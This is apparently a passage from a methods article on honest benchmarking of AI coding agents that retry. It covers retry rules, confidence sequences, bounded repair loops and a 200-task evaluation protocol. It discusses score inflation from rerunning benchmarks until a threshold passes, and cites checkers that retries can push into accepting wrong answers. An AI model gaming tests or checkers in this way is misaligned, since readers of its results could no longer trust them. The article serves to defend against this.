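Confidence sequences, e-processes and Bayesian methods let an evaluator stop early, but not discard failures. Suppose the sceptic with the 1.4 and 0.6 payouts sees only whether each three-try loop ended in success. An agent with a 50% chance per attempt succeeds in 87.5% of those loops. The sceptic reaches 20 units after about 14 tasks on average and wrongly concludes that the agent's single-attempt rate is above 50%. Ville's inequality doesn't apply, because the payouts were fair for a 50% chance of success, not 87.5%.

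Even when a log includes every attempt, an interval computed from it can estimate the wrong quantity. When success chances vary, Howard and colleagues' intervals estimate the average chance over the attempts made so far, and retries give hard tasks more weight in that average. For the agent that solves exactly half of the tasks, a confidence sequence on all attempts would converge on the same 25% as before. It would be valid for the success rate per attempt, which is not the number benchmark readers expect.

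### The rules one by one

| Rule | Target quantity | Valid? | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | Success on one attempt | Yes, whatever happens afterwards | The order of attempts and the result of the first |
| Fixed k, all attempts kept | pass@1, pass@k or pass^k | Yes | All k results for every task |
| Capped retries, reported as such | Success within K attempts | Yes, if a separate test grades the final answer | The cap, the signal that ends the loop, and every attempt |
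| Outcome-blind reruns | Success when no outside fault occurs | Yes, if the trigger is unrelated to the result | The cause and time of each fault, and the replaced attempt |
| Reruns of errors only | Success among attempts that finish | Not for one attempt, unless errors are unrelated to success | Every error, so that readers can calculate a range |
| Retry until success | Average number of attempts per success (inverse sampling) | Not for a success rate | The number of attempts on each task |
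| Rerun the benchmark until it passes a threshold | None | No | Every full run, in order |

Rerunning a benchmark until the agent passes a threshold is the easiest rule to abuse. If an agent solves 50% of a 500-task set on average, about one full run in five will score at least 52%. A developer who reruns the benchmark until that happens will need about five runs on average, even if the agent hasn't improved. If the developer publishes every run, the first run's score is still an unbiased estimate of the agent's success rate, and a confidence sequence computed from all the runs is also valid.

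The table treats capped retries as valid, but a cap on each step may not limit the total number of attempts. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies workflows in which a late step that fails can send work back to an earlier, finished step. If each step has its own limit on such repairs, two steps can keep restarting each other forever. With a single repair limit for the whole workflow, the process must end, and the maximum number of attempts is the sum of the steps' attempt caps multiplied by one more than the number of repairs allowed. Twelve steps with three attempts each and two repairs can use 108 attempts, so a developer who reports only "up to three attempts" leaves out most of the retry policy.

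The final answer also needs a test that the loop never used, because each retry gives an imperfect checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that test cases already used to repair a checker can be misleading. Their repaired checkers accepted none of the 209 deliberately broken outputs that had guided the repairs, but accepted 23.3% when the team froze the checkers and introduced new kinds of defect. Their system also records every verdict in a log that allows additions but no deletions, so an outsider can confirm that each finished step has a checker's verdict.

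### A protocol for 200 tasks

Suppose a team wants to know whether its coding agent solves more than half of its tasks on the first attempt. The product makes up to three attempts, so the team also wants the success rate with retries. The team has 200 tasks, randomly sampled from the work the product is meant to do, and wants to stop early if the answer is obvious.

1. Before the first run, the team writes down both target quantities, the cap of three attempts, the dates of the looks in terms of finished tasks, and the faults that justify a rerun. It freezes the agent and puts the tasks in random order.
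2. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the task. The loop ends when the project's existing tests pass or after the third attempt. The agent cannot reach the hidden tests used for grading.
3. The harness saves every attempt, including those that crash.
4. After each batch of 50 tasks, everyone waits until all 50 have finished, since leaving out slow tasks could favour those the agent finds easy.
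5. A reviewer classifies the crashes using only system errors and records of memory and network use, without the agent's name, its work or any score. Provider outages and hardware faults earn one rerun. Timeouts, refusals, exhausted memory and unclear cases count as failed attempts.
6. Someone outside the team then runs the hidden tests on the first and last answer to each task, and tells the team only whether to stop or continue.

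Step 6 grades the first answer even if the agent rejected it, since otherwise the agent's own checker would influence the first-attempt rate.

The team allows an overall error rate of 5%. It allocates a third of a percentage point to each of the first three looks and four points to the last. At each look, the team compares the number of first-attempt successes with two limits.

| Tasks finished | Error allowed | Stop and conclude "more than half" at | Stop and conclude "less than half" at |
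|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33% | 36 or more | 14 or fewer |
| 100 | 0.33% | 65 or more | 35 or fewer |
| 150 | 0.33% | 93 or more | 57 or fewer |
| 200 | 4% | 115 or more | 85 or fewer |

With only 200 tasks, a few planned looks at the results are a better tradeoff than a confidence sequence, which would let the team check the results after every task. Even a well-tuned confidence sequence has a half-width of 10.7 points at that sample size. Four planned looks give about 7 points, barely more than the 6.7 for an interval with no early looks.

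If the agent had solved 65 of the first 100 tasks, the team would have stopped there. The interval would have run from 50.3% to 77.3%, and 65% would probably have overstated the agent's true success rate, as happens in trials that stop early for benefit. The team would then have to report that it stopped at the second of four planned looks.

Suppose instead that the counts at the four looks are 30, 63, 91 and 124, so the evaluation runs to the end. Nine first attempts crashed. The reviewer attributed six to outside faults and three to the agent, and four of the six reruns succeeded. Without those four, the agent solved 120 tasks on the first attempt, or 60.0%. If all nine crashed attempts had succeeded, the figure would have been 64.5%. With up to three attempts, the last answer was right on 151 tasks.

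Each interval below uses Wilson's formula for proportions with the four points of error left for the final look, and the 95% applies to each rate separately. The team should report the result in this sentence:

> On 200 randomly ordered tasks, the agent solved 62.0% on the first attempt (95% interval 54.8% to 68.7%, allowing for four planned looks at the data) and 75.5% (68.8% to 81.2%) with up to three attempts, stopping when the project's existing tests passed. The team reran six first attempts after a reviewer who had not seen the scores attributed the problems to outside faults. The first-attempt rate would be 60.0% if all nine crashed attempts counted as failures and 64.5% if they all counted as successes.
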